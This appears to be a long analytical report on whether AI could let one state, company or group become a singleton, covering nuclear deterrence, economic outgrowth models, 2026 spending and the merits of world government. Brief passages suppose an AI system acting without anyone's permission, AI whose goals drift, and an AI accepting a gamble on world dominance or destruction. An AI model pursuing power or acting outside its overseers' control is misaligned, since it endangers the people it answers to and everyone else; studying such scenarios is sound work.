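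A state could become very powerful without doing any of this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, uses "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that lets a state subdue rivals while nuclear deterrence continues. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would let one state create a singleton by force, because under subnuclear dominance a nuclear-armed rival could still refuse to be ruled.

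#### Why deterrence may survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. AI might make hidden weapons much easier to find, but an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at almost the same moment, without having tested the whole plan. Even if an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 20 hidden launchers, and the chances were independent, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single failure could be catastrophic for the attacker.

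The defender also doesn't need equally good AI, because it can use decoys, hide its weapons better or move them more often, and many of these measures are cheap. Even a small increase in the attacker's doubt may be enough to deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that highly capable AI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. As Rendall and colleagues describe his view, even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

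Some strategists think an imperfect attack can still be useful. Winter-Levy explains that American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer can hit American cities. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and a country that expected to lose only two could make more credible threats. AI could therefore increase a leading country's bargaining power long before it made retaliation impossible. But a government that wanted to rule its rivals, rather than win a dispute with them, would have to accept the risk of retaliation repeatedly.

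#### Why it may not

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that deterrence has held because missile defence is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can't afford to defend itself against a large arsenal. Pimpale expects AI to automate most of the intellectual work in military research and production, possibly cutting costs tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, the leader's interceptors fall to $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, so the leader can build defences faster than the rival can build missiles.

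The numbers don't quite support the example. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, whereas a tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two space-launch companies, which spent 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration, and the remaining 31–51% on production. If AI eliminated all the research and administration costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths.

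Pimpale gives reasons to expect larger savings in military work. Components are expensive partly because of the research and testing behind them, and secret projects need a lot of paperwork and staff with security clearances. But the argument makes a stronger case that the leader's costs would fall than that they would fall far enough. It also requires that only the leader has these savings for years, because large defences take years to build. A follower three to ten months behind could soon use similar AI to make cheaper missiles and decoys.

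#### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very rapid progress. If AI improves faster than nuclear-armed states can adapt, one of them might be vulnerable for a time. The danger would be greatest if the leader could find hidden weapons by analysing intelligence it already had, since the follower might not notice the change. A large new system of sensors or missile defences would be much easier to see, so the follower would have time to respond.

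*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a stronger version of the argument. It argues that technological progress has always been slow enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, but that automated military research could put one state years or decades ahead before the others reacted. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, agrees that AI is making it possible to track mobile targets that used to be safe. But he thinks no technical advantage lasts long, because other countries copy it or find something better. An advantage that lasted only a few months would still give a leader enough time to attack, but it would be much less useful to one that wanted to spend several years disarming its rivals.

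*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the impression that an adversary could find a country's nuclear forces might undermine deterrence, even if those forces were still safe. A country that feared this might put its weapons on higher alert or, short of war, threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects. States have also started preventive wars to avoid being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless research programme, but they think the risk would be greater if one side could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. A country with a lead that looks decisive may therefore be in the most danger just before it can use that lead.

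For the leads of late 2026, the stronger case is that deterrence would survive. An attacker would need to be nearly certain about systems it couldn't test, and its rivals would be only months behind. This reasoning applies much less to a superintelligence with abilities nobody has yet imagined. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether such a system could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

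### How quickly institutions can use a lead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) also note that recent advances have favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics and science. Much of what a conqueror would have to do is open-ended, such as disarming a rival or governing a hostile population, and nobody can check in advance whether a plan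 for either will work.

Military experience gives some support to the argument about institutions. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior security officials, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that can't absorb new technology to a person with a wired jaw sitting in front of a feast.

Drones are a current example. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, writes that the United States planned in December 2025 to raise its production of military drones to 300,000 by 2027. Ukraine, with a much smaller economy and no leading AI company, expected to make ten million in 2026. Ferguson blames the gap on rigid American institutions and weak manufacturing, but he thinks AI strongly favours major powers if they reorganise to use it. The United States' lead in AI models has not automatically given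 it a military lead, though it might be able to turn one into the other later.

Slow institutions can also hurt the follower. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that countries usually take a very long time to change the systems their strategic defence depends on. Pruet and colleagues give the example of AI speeding up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. By 2040, researchers would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The last of 12 planned American missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, and the science would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life. However, the leader would gain nothing until it turned the research into working equipment, and its own procurement might be just as slow.

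The argument from institutions is strongest against conquest by a democracy, which needs budgets, trained staff and public consent. A dictator willing to hand decisions to AI could move faster. An AI system acting on its own might not wait for anyone's permission, but it would still need factories, energy and a way to protect them.

Slow adoption by the leader raises D, the lead needed to dominate. If a country needs five years to turn a discovery into a working military force, a lead of six weeks or even ten months gives its rivals plenty of time to respond. Ordinary competition would then produce a singleton only if the lead grew to several years or AI made the whole process, including construction and training, much faster. A backer might try to pay for a longer lead and a faster process, so these delays count more against the default condition than against the investment condition.

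### Whether competition must end in a singleton

A singleton could still form in the distant future even if a lead today is too short to create one. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. His main historical evidence is a trend towards larger political units. People lived first in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have recently added regional alliances and international organisations. Bostrom argues that this trend leads to a singleton if it continues.

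He also thinks better surveillance, reliable lie detection, communications and AI might make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography might make central control harder. Disasters could create public support for a singleton. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, each followed a world war.

The trend is less smooth than this summary suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up into independent states. International organisations have multiplied since then, but most can't enforce their decisions against a powerful member. Cooperation at a larger scale is therefore only weak evidence that anyone will gain the power to prevent all challenges.

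In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that two pressures lead towards a world state. Military technology makes war steadily more destructive, which gives states a reason to accept a common authority. People and states also struggle to be recognised as equals, and Wendt thinks this struggle cannot end until a world state guarantees recognition to everyone. He expected a collection of states to develop shared rules, then a wider world society, then collective security, and finally a world state, perhaps in 100 to 200 years.

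Wendt's argument favours a cooperative singleton over one created by conquest, because he thought a world empire's subjects would keep demanding recognition and make it unstable. An AI-backed conqueror might suppress those demands in ways that earlier empires could not. More destructive weapons could also fail to produce a world state, since nuclear deterrence has so far let the great powers avoid war with one another while remaining independent.

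#### The arithmetic of a one-way change

Hoffman gives a more abstract reason to expect a singleton. Competition between several powers can produce a singleton, which would then have the motive and the ability to suppress any new rival. If the world can move from several powers to one but not back, it seems that it must do so sooner or later.

Suppose that the chance of a singleton forming is 0.5% every year. The chance that one has formed after n years is then

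1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

This gives 5% after ten years, 39% after 100 years and 99% after 1,000. Even a small yearly chance becomes a near-certainty if it never changes and nothing can reverse the result. For someone planning for the next decade, however, the relevant figure is 5%.

The 0.5% figure is only an illustration, and a constant yearly chance that high is hard to reconcile with history. If it had applied for the past 1,000 years, there would have been a 99% chance of a singleton by now. An obvious explanation for why none emerged is that nobody could have ruled the whole world before modern transport and communications. If so, the yearly chance has changed in the past and could change again.

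If the yearly chance of a singleton forming declines fast enough, a singleton never becomes certain. If that chance starts at 0.5% and falls each year by 1% of its current value, the chance that a singleton ever forms is only about 39%, which is what the constant rate produced in a single century. The total approaches 100% only if the yearly chances add up to an unlimited sum. They might not if countries got steadily better at protecting their ability to retaliate, or learned to manage common dangers without merging. AI could also make the yearly chance rise for a time, in which case the constant rate would be too low.

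#### Whether a singleton could break up

Bostrom is more cautious than Hoffman about permanence. He says a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. In a world of many states, a badly governed country may lose its people to emigration, fall behind its competitors, or copy a more successful neighbour. A singleton would have no competitors or neighbours, so a bad one could last much longer than a bad government does now.

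Part of the claim that singletons last is true by definition, since a world government that collapsed in a civil war would not have been a full singleton. This doesn't tell us how likely a real world government is to meet the definition. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues that no government could literally meet it, because nothing can prevent the end of the universe or the exhaustion of some essential resource. That is correct but matters little for politics, since these events would not restore competition between independent powers. Rebellion, disputed successions and AI systems whose goals drift apart are more relevant dangers.

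The arithmetic changes a great deal if a dominant power can break up. Let a be the yearly chance that one forms and b the yearly chance that an existing one breaks up. In the long run, the world spends a share a/(a + b) of its time under a single power. With a at 0.5%, the chance that one is in place at a given date is as follows:

| Yearly chance of breaking up | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
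|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 50% |
| 1% | 26% | 33% |

If a dominant power has a 0.1% chance of breaking up each year, the forecast changes little in the first century, but control by a single power no longer becomes nearly certain later. At 1%, the average dominant power lasts 100 years, and the world is divided two thirds of the time. The long-run forecast therefore depends as much on whether AI could make a government nearly unbreakable as on how often someone comes close to ruling the world.

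#### Settlements out of reach

Distance could also prevent one power from ruling everyone. Suppose a singleton has a 0.5% chance of forming each year and, until one forms, independent settlers have the same chance of leaving for somewhere in space that no power on Earth can reach. The singleton would form first only about half the time. If the settlers were twice as likely to leave each year, it would form first about a third of the time.

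If the settlers were too far away for any contact, Earth could still have a singleton under Bostrom's definition. But that singleton would not rule all of humanity, and each distant settlement might eventually form its own.

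## Estimating what a deliberate attempt would cost

Ordinary competition left the leading AI company about six weeks ahead in late 2026, and the United States at most ten months ahead of China. An actor that wanted to dominate would have to secure a longer lead, a way to keep rivals from copying its technology, and enough factories and power stations to outproduce them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what this would take, and whether the country that leads in AI could grow to such a large share of the world economy that it dominated all others without attacking them. He calls his conclusions speculative and tentative.

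### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries' output has doubled roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do all cognitive and physical work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, and its growth rate would rise as its economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

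He illustrates the idea with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose a leader produces 60 units a year and the rest of the world produces 40, the two don't trade, and k is 0.0005. The leader then initially grows at 3% a year and the rest of the world at 2%.

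| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Four months later, the leader's output in the formula becomes infinite, so the formula can describe growth only until resources or technology run out.

As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the lead in time never changes. The rest of the world follows the same curve about 17 years behind, but the gap in output widens as growth speeds up. Davidson uses this to work out how fast growth would have to become. At today's 3% growth, a country with 50% more output than another is about 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would be seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much as the follower.

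### Getting past half of world output

The example leaves out trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so growth should be compared between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc with 75%, which would initially grow three times as fast under the formula. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. He doubts that the United States could reach that position by bargaining, because its share would shrink towards zero without a deal, so it would have little to threaten the others with.

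AI might raise the United States' share of world output from about 25% to more than half. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and Davidson supposes that AI could give the United States a similar boost. Multiplying 25% by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1:3. An eightfold increase makes it 8:3, which gives the United States 8/11 of world output, or about 73%, which he rounds to "about 70%". The same calculation would raise China's share from about 20% to two thirds.

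The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison with Britain is weak. Britain's rise took 400 years, more than half of them before the Industrial Revolution, and never brought it close to a majority of world output. However, the United States would reach half if its output tripled relative to everyone else's, and China would if its output quadrupled, so neither needs an eightfold boost.

An alliance could reach a majority of world output sooner. Davidson counts about 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. The total is 50.5%, so the alliance would lose its majority if any one of them stayed out. Its lead would also be tiny. At 3% growth a year, its output would be eight months ahead of the rest of the world's. With that lead, it would become 128 times as large as its rivals only if both sides eventually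 doubled their output about every five weeks.

### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Chipmaking, for example, has essential steps in several countries, including the Netherlands, where ASML builds chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that the United States stops trading after gaining a majority of world output, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The US share would stay the same, so the country would still be on course to outgrow the others. He thinks it could threaten to stop trading to negotiate a deal that avoided the loss, or could withdraw from trade gradually.

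How long a country takes to recover from cutting its ties depends on when it does so. In Davidson's formula, a country that loses two thirds of its output needs 2/g years to recover, where g is its growth rate before the loss. That is 67 years if it was growing at 3% a year, but only two years if it was growing at 100%. A government would therefore do better to wait for rapid growth before cutting its ties, although rivals could use the delay to copy its technology.

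The losses might also be unequal. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its former output while everyone else fell only to half. Each side would then produce 20% of the original world total, and the leader would have lost its majority.

### Keeping technology at home

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by copying technology. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A company that sells access to its AI also lets customers train their own models on its outputs. Rivals can copy a physical product, such as a robot, by taking apart and studying just a few of them.

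There is also an economic reason to expect copying. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI systems might therefore show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. If several American companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The first robots would then build more robots in Germany, so much of the new industry would develop outside the United States.

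To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many sales that would make the country richer. An exporter considers its own profit from a sale, but has little reason to consider whether the sale helps a foreign economy catch up. Davidson concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. His case belongs under the investment condition because firms pursuing short-run profit would share too much technology.

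He suggests two possible backers. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run its government and economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on chip exports to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries. He thinks the second is more likely, partly because excluding other democracies would conflict with many Americans' values.

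Events in 2026 show that a government can restrict access quickly. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* recounts that the first organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April were all American, and that Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend access. An executive order later gave the American government exclusive access to leading models for up to 30 days before their public release. The administration also used its export-control powers to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 temporarily. But holding back a finished model for a month or two is much easier than keeping its methods secret for years.

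Leicht thinks followers may find it harder to keep up anyway, because computing power is becoming more expensive and Chinese companies seem to be giving up their commitment to publishing model weights. If so, the leader would have to spend less on preventing diffusion. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so followers can still get some help from published models.

### Whether AI makes coordination cheaper

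Blocking diffusion requires many firms and officials to act together, and AI might make that easier. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that could replace human workers throughout a company. Large companies already have important advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but they stop growing because the work of coordinating people increases faster than the number of people. If every pair of employees had to coordinate, for example, ten people would form 45 pairs and 100 people would form 4,950.

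A company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid most of the costs that come from employees' conflicting interests, so it could grow much larger. A state could put its whole economy under copies of one AI, and Dai thinks it might then outcompete states that refused to do the same. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lead in industry despite coming second in AI.

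The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether competition would force countries to centralise in this way, since an inefficient country doesn't go out of business as a firm does. Dai replied that an inefficient country would still lose resources and bargaining power. Dai also gave as a reason for caution that many intellectuals once expected, on theory alone, that Soviet central planning would outperform markets. Loyal AI workers would remove some of the problems that planners had with people, but a plan could still be wrong about what to produce.

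### The danger of setting a precedent

Members of a bloc that outgrew the world would learn how to do the same to each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start the process.

He doubts this would always deter them. Members might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no smaller faction could use to justify excluding the rest. AI might also help them make binding promises. A single country has less to fear, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

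The ideological answer is less convincing for the American alliance. The United States would provide 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points, so it would need only one ally, even Australia, to outgrow all the others in a second round. The allies would know this when deciding whether to join, and might demand access to American AI or chips as protection. Giving them that access would make it harder to keep the technology inside the bloc.

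### Whether a small country could do it

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that a leader might not need much effort to block diffusion. As he had argued in 2019, technology leaks at human speed even when AI speeds up research. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast while foreign engineers still needed a year to copy a product, the leader would make a century of progress in that year. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would replace the people who now know the important secrets. Kokotajlo therefore thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a large head start in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a few years would definitely be enough, and a few months might be.

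Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. A German company could use American or Chinese AI to study an American robot, and would start with more clues than the inventor had. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but he was imagining that only the leader had superintelligence. Davidson then conceded that in a very fast explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, so copying could come too late.

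The two still disagreed about how quickly industry would follow. Davidson expected software progress to slow eventually, so that followers could get almost equally good AI while the leader was still building factories. Kokotajlo thought the leader might have most of the world's useful capital by then. Davidson added that the leader would need help from companies like ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the second-placed developer.

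Kokotajlo himself noticed a further difficulty with the small-country case. He first imagined Israel six months ahead with 5% of the world's computing power, but withdrew the example because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly. A small country would therefore need a lot of computing power as well as better software, and it would have to buy most of the chips from the countries it hoped to outgrow.

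### One company against the world

Davidson also finds it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, then protecting its lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. AI would eventually do far more cognitive work than people, so the monopolist would control nearly all cognitive work. But production also needs buildings and machines, and the company would have to acquire over half of the world's supply of them before a competitor caught up.

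Davidson estimates this stock at about $400 trillion, based on world output of $100 trillion a year and four dollars of capital for each dollar of output. No company could buy half of that. It would have to build machinery that made more machinery. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of such capital, which then doubles every month for nine months:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

This is more than the $400 trillion that everyone else has. A month earlier the company would have had only $256 trillion, so losing its monopoly a few weeks early could ruin the plan.

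The calculation depends mainly on how fast the machinery can reproduce. Davidson expected a doubling time of about one year just after AGI arrives. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion. He later added a note saying that he had measured the doubling time from too early a point. The relevant doubling time is the one after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, when the company would have much more capable systems and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

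This made the scenario more plausible to him, but he still bet against it. In the version he then considered most plausible, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double in number every month at first and faster later. Monthly doubling alone would increase that capital to only $16 trillion in six months. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

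Binder, who commented on a draft of Davidson's essay, also estimates a doubling time of about one year in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with similar tables of equipment, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced all workers and all output were reinvested. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. New technology, which the calculation leaves out, would probably make growth faster.

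Growth would be slower at first, because few robots exist and the tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Some work might still need people. If humans had to do one task in 20, a company as large as today's whole economy would need about a twentieth of today's workforce, and it would have to persuade those people to work for it.

The same arithmetic works for countries. If everyone else's capital stayed constant, the United States, with a quarter of the world's capital, would need 1.6 doublings to overtake the rest of the world combined, and a country with half a per cent would need 7.6. If capital doubled every year, the United States would need a 19-month head start and the smaller country more than seven years. Nineteen months is nearly twice the longest estimate of the American lead over China in late 2026. It is also optimistic,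 because it assumes all existing American capital could reproduce without human labour.

### How much economic superiority is enough

A country might not have to produce 99% of world output to dominate. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an economy twice the size of a rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, which is the lead that Kokotajlo thought sufficient for conquest. Output has recently taken 30 years to double, which fits their estimate. But the estimate holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. In Binder's calculation, a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production, but the economy grows by building more of the same machines, so the country would have more weapons but not necessarily better ones.

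Nuclear deterrence could still protect the rival. Davidson's essay set military matters aside, and he agreed this was an oversight when Winter-Levy objected. He added that an enormous economic advantage would probably bring a technological one, which might eventually let the leader remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. If so, the leader would have to pay for the research and weapons needed to do this, as well as for outgrowing everyone.

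### Resources in space

An economic lead based on better technology may not last, because the leader's progress slows as it approaches the limits of what technology can do, and others can then catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space before this happens. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than anyone on the ground.

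Suppose the leader produces 90% of world output because of its better technology, but has only 60% of the Earth's resources. Once everyone else has the same technology, its share falls to 60%. But if it has taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it keeps about 90% of output indefinitely.

In this example, expanding into space preserves the leader's share but doesn't increase it. A country with 60% of world output could become dominant through space only if arriving first let it take much more than 60% of the resources there. Davidson considers this plausible but leaves the question open. The other countries would have a strong reason to resist, especially if they expected the leader to use the resources against them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, so taking most of the solar system would be hard to reconcile with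 Davidson's idea of a country that dominates without breaking international norms.

### What companies and governments were spending in 2026

By late 2026, $1 trillion, about what the United States was spending on defence each year, was no longer an extraordinary amount for the AI industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes xAI) expected to spend up to $828 billion on capital investment that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). The first four had together invested over $2 trillion in their history (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Alphabet alone had promised more than $1 trillion of future spending on equipment, energy and leases, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier (金融界, *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元*, 2026).

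Davidson's hypothetical company would need a different kind of investment, because data centres can help design factories but can't build copies of themselves. The money also belongs to several rivals, and much of it pays for commitments that run for years or decades. 金融界 reports that Meta had more than $800 billion of such commitments, nearly half of them data-centre leases of up to 30 years.

Spending is growing fast, but it is far from doubling every month. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the largest data-centre companies' investment rose from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, a rate that doubles spending in about 13 months. Forecasters expected about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and little growth over the next three years.

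Private funding may be close to a limit for now. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Concern about this spending helped reduce the value of Nasdaq 100 companies by over $1 trillion in one day. Investors already uneasy about spending that might make a profit would presumably be less willing to fund an attempt that gave up sales in order to dominate.

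A state could accept the loss of profit, but no American project in 2026 was on that scale. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission had commitments of just over $5 billion across 278 projects that use AI to speed up research (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is about 0.6% of what the five companies planned to invest. Total federal funding for science was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

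President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is a task force, though its name sounds more like a bid for dominance. Fortune's *Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) describes plans for it to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. People who want a larger state effort often compare it to the Manhattan Project, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that this kind of analogy is leading AI policy astray. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon that nobody was selling, a state AI project would have to take over, or compete with, an industry that already sells its products around the world.

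A rough estimate of the cost of an American attempt can start from existing spending. If the government stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from selling their models, it would have to replace about $105 billion in annualised revenue, based on figures from summer 2026. Without the prospect of sales, investors might also stop paying for data centres, leaving the government to cover up to another $828 billion a year. The total could reach about $930 billion a year, nearly as much as the defence budget. A ban on foreign sales alone would cost much less, but neither version includes the cost of automated factories, lost imports or protection against sabotage.

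The United States could afford an effort of this size if it considered AI as important as defence. The five companies' planned investment already equals a little under 3% of American output, not far below the 3.6% at which leads grow in Sytsma's flywheel case. Time may be a tighter constraint than money. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double even after investors start investing heavily in automation, and a follower ten months behind would be building its own robots for most of that time.

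## Choosing a strategy in each condition

Suppose one government, company or funder plans for the long run while everyone else takes the quickest profit. Hoffman calls this stage "nonsocial foresight" in *Paths to singleton*. If the planner knows which of the three conditions holds, it knows what it could achieve. It still has to decide whether it wants a singleton, and how much it would risk to create or stop one.

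### What a singleton could solve

Bostrom favours a good singleton mainly because it could solve coordination problems such as arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war. He also worries that a state or small group might reach superintelligence first and take enormous resources for itself. A singleton that already existed by then might share the benefits more fairly.

A less familiar problem is a wasteful race to settle space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how competition would select the settlers at the frontier. Those who stopped to enjoy a star system's resources would fall behind those who burned them to travel further. In a standard economic model of such contests, two equal rivals each win a share of a prize in proportion to what they spend. Each ends up spending a quarter of the prize's value, so half of it is lost. A singleton could avoid this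 loss by dividing the prize equally.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) examines the physics and finds much less waste. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, so beyond some point more fuel doesn't help, and the energy needed to reach that point is tiny compared with what the settlers would gain. Rivals might still launch huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of winning. Sandberg also warns that groups that lost contact before agreeing on good rules could waste a great deal. This is a reason to agree on rules before anyone leaves, but a weak reason to want a permanent world ruler, and it hardly matters to someone planning for the next 20 years.

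Bostrom's remaining concern is that competition might gradually change people, or their successors, for the worse. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", meaning one that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Digital minds might evolve much faster, since their owners could copy them and modify them to work harder. In an extreme case Bostrom imagined, they might stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete.

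A world government could ban changes like these, but Assadi names two alternatives. Independent powers might coordinate well enough to enforce a ban themselves, or defence might become so much easier than attack that each power could safely ignore its competitors. A singleton is therefore one possible remedy for harmful competition, and it would work only if the singleton chose to use its power that way.

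### What a singleton could make worse

Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Outside rivals can correct a failing state, but a singleton has none. A singleton could reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within its borders, but a bad singleton would have little reason to do so.

Outside rivals also make it harder for a dictatorship to last. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian state survives only if it handles succession well. As long as freer countries exist, such a state must either expose its potential leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this choice. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps to solve the succession problem as the main technological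 danger. AI could be such a technology. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, and that operators might be able to reset one whose goals had drifted.

In a LessWrong post on the risks and benefits of world government, Stuart Armstrong is less pessimistic about dictatorships. He concludes from an informal look at history that they are not very stable, citing the Soviet Union and China, which improved from within after Stalin and Mao died. But he admits that there is no good historical example of a large, modern democracy without neighbours. Tokugawa Japan was isolated, but it was neither modern nor democratic.

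Armstrong proposes counting a singleton as acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today, then weighing the disasters it would prevent against the chance that it would become a lasting tyranny. Suppose a divided world has a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a singleton would reduce this to 5% but add a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the singleton is safer, with a total risk of 15%.

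A reform such as complete government transparency might cut the risk of tyranny to 5%. That would make the singleton better, but the planner would have preferred the singleton anyway. The reform would change the choice only if it lowered the singleton's total risk from above 20% to below 20%. Armstrong uses this point to explain why arguments about the ideal constitution for a world government can fail to address whether to have one.

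A commenter on his post doubted that a world government would prevent much violence, since existing governments already face secession, revolution and terrorism. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could suppress any such threat to its rule. But it would need surveillance and policing to do so, and a tyrant would need the same tools to stay in power.

### How an actor's values change the sum

A state that holds a quarter of the world's resources might consider a gamble with an even chance of winning everything or losing everything. If each additional unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last, the gamble doubles its expected value. If value rises with the square root of resources, a quarter of the world is worth half as much as the whole, and the gamble breaks even. If the state values its quarter at 90% of the whole, it should refuse.

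A commenter under Grace's reading-group post applied this reasoning to the American nuclear monopoly. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world dominance and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI system that was not averse to risk and wanted the resources of distant galaxies might accept it, as might a ruler with unlimited ambitions.

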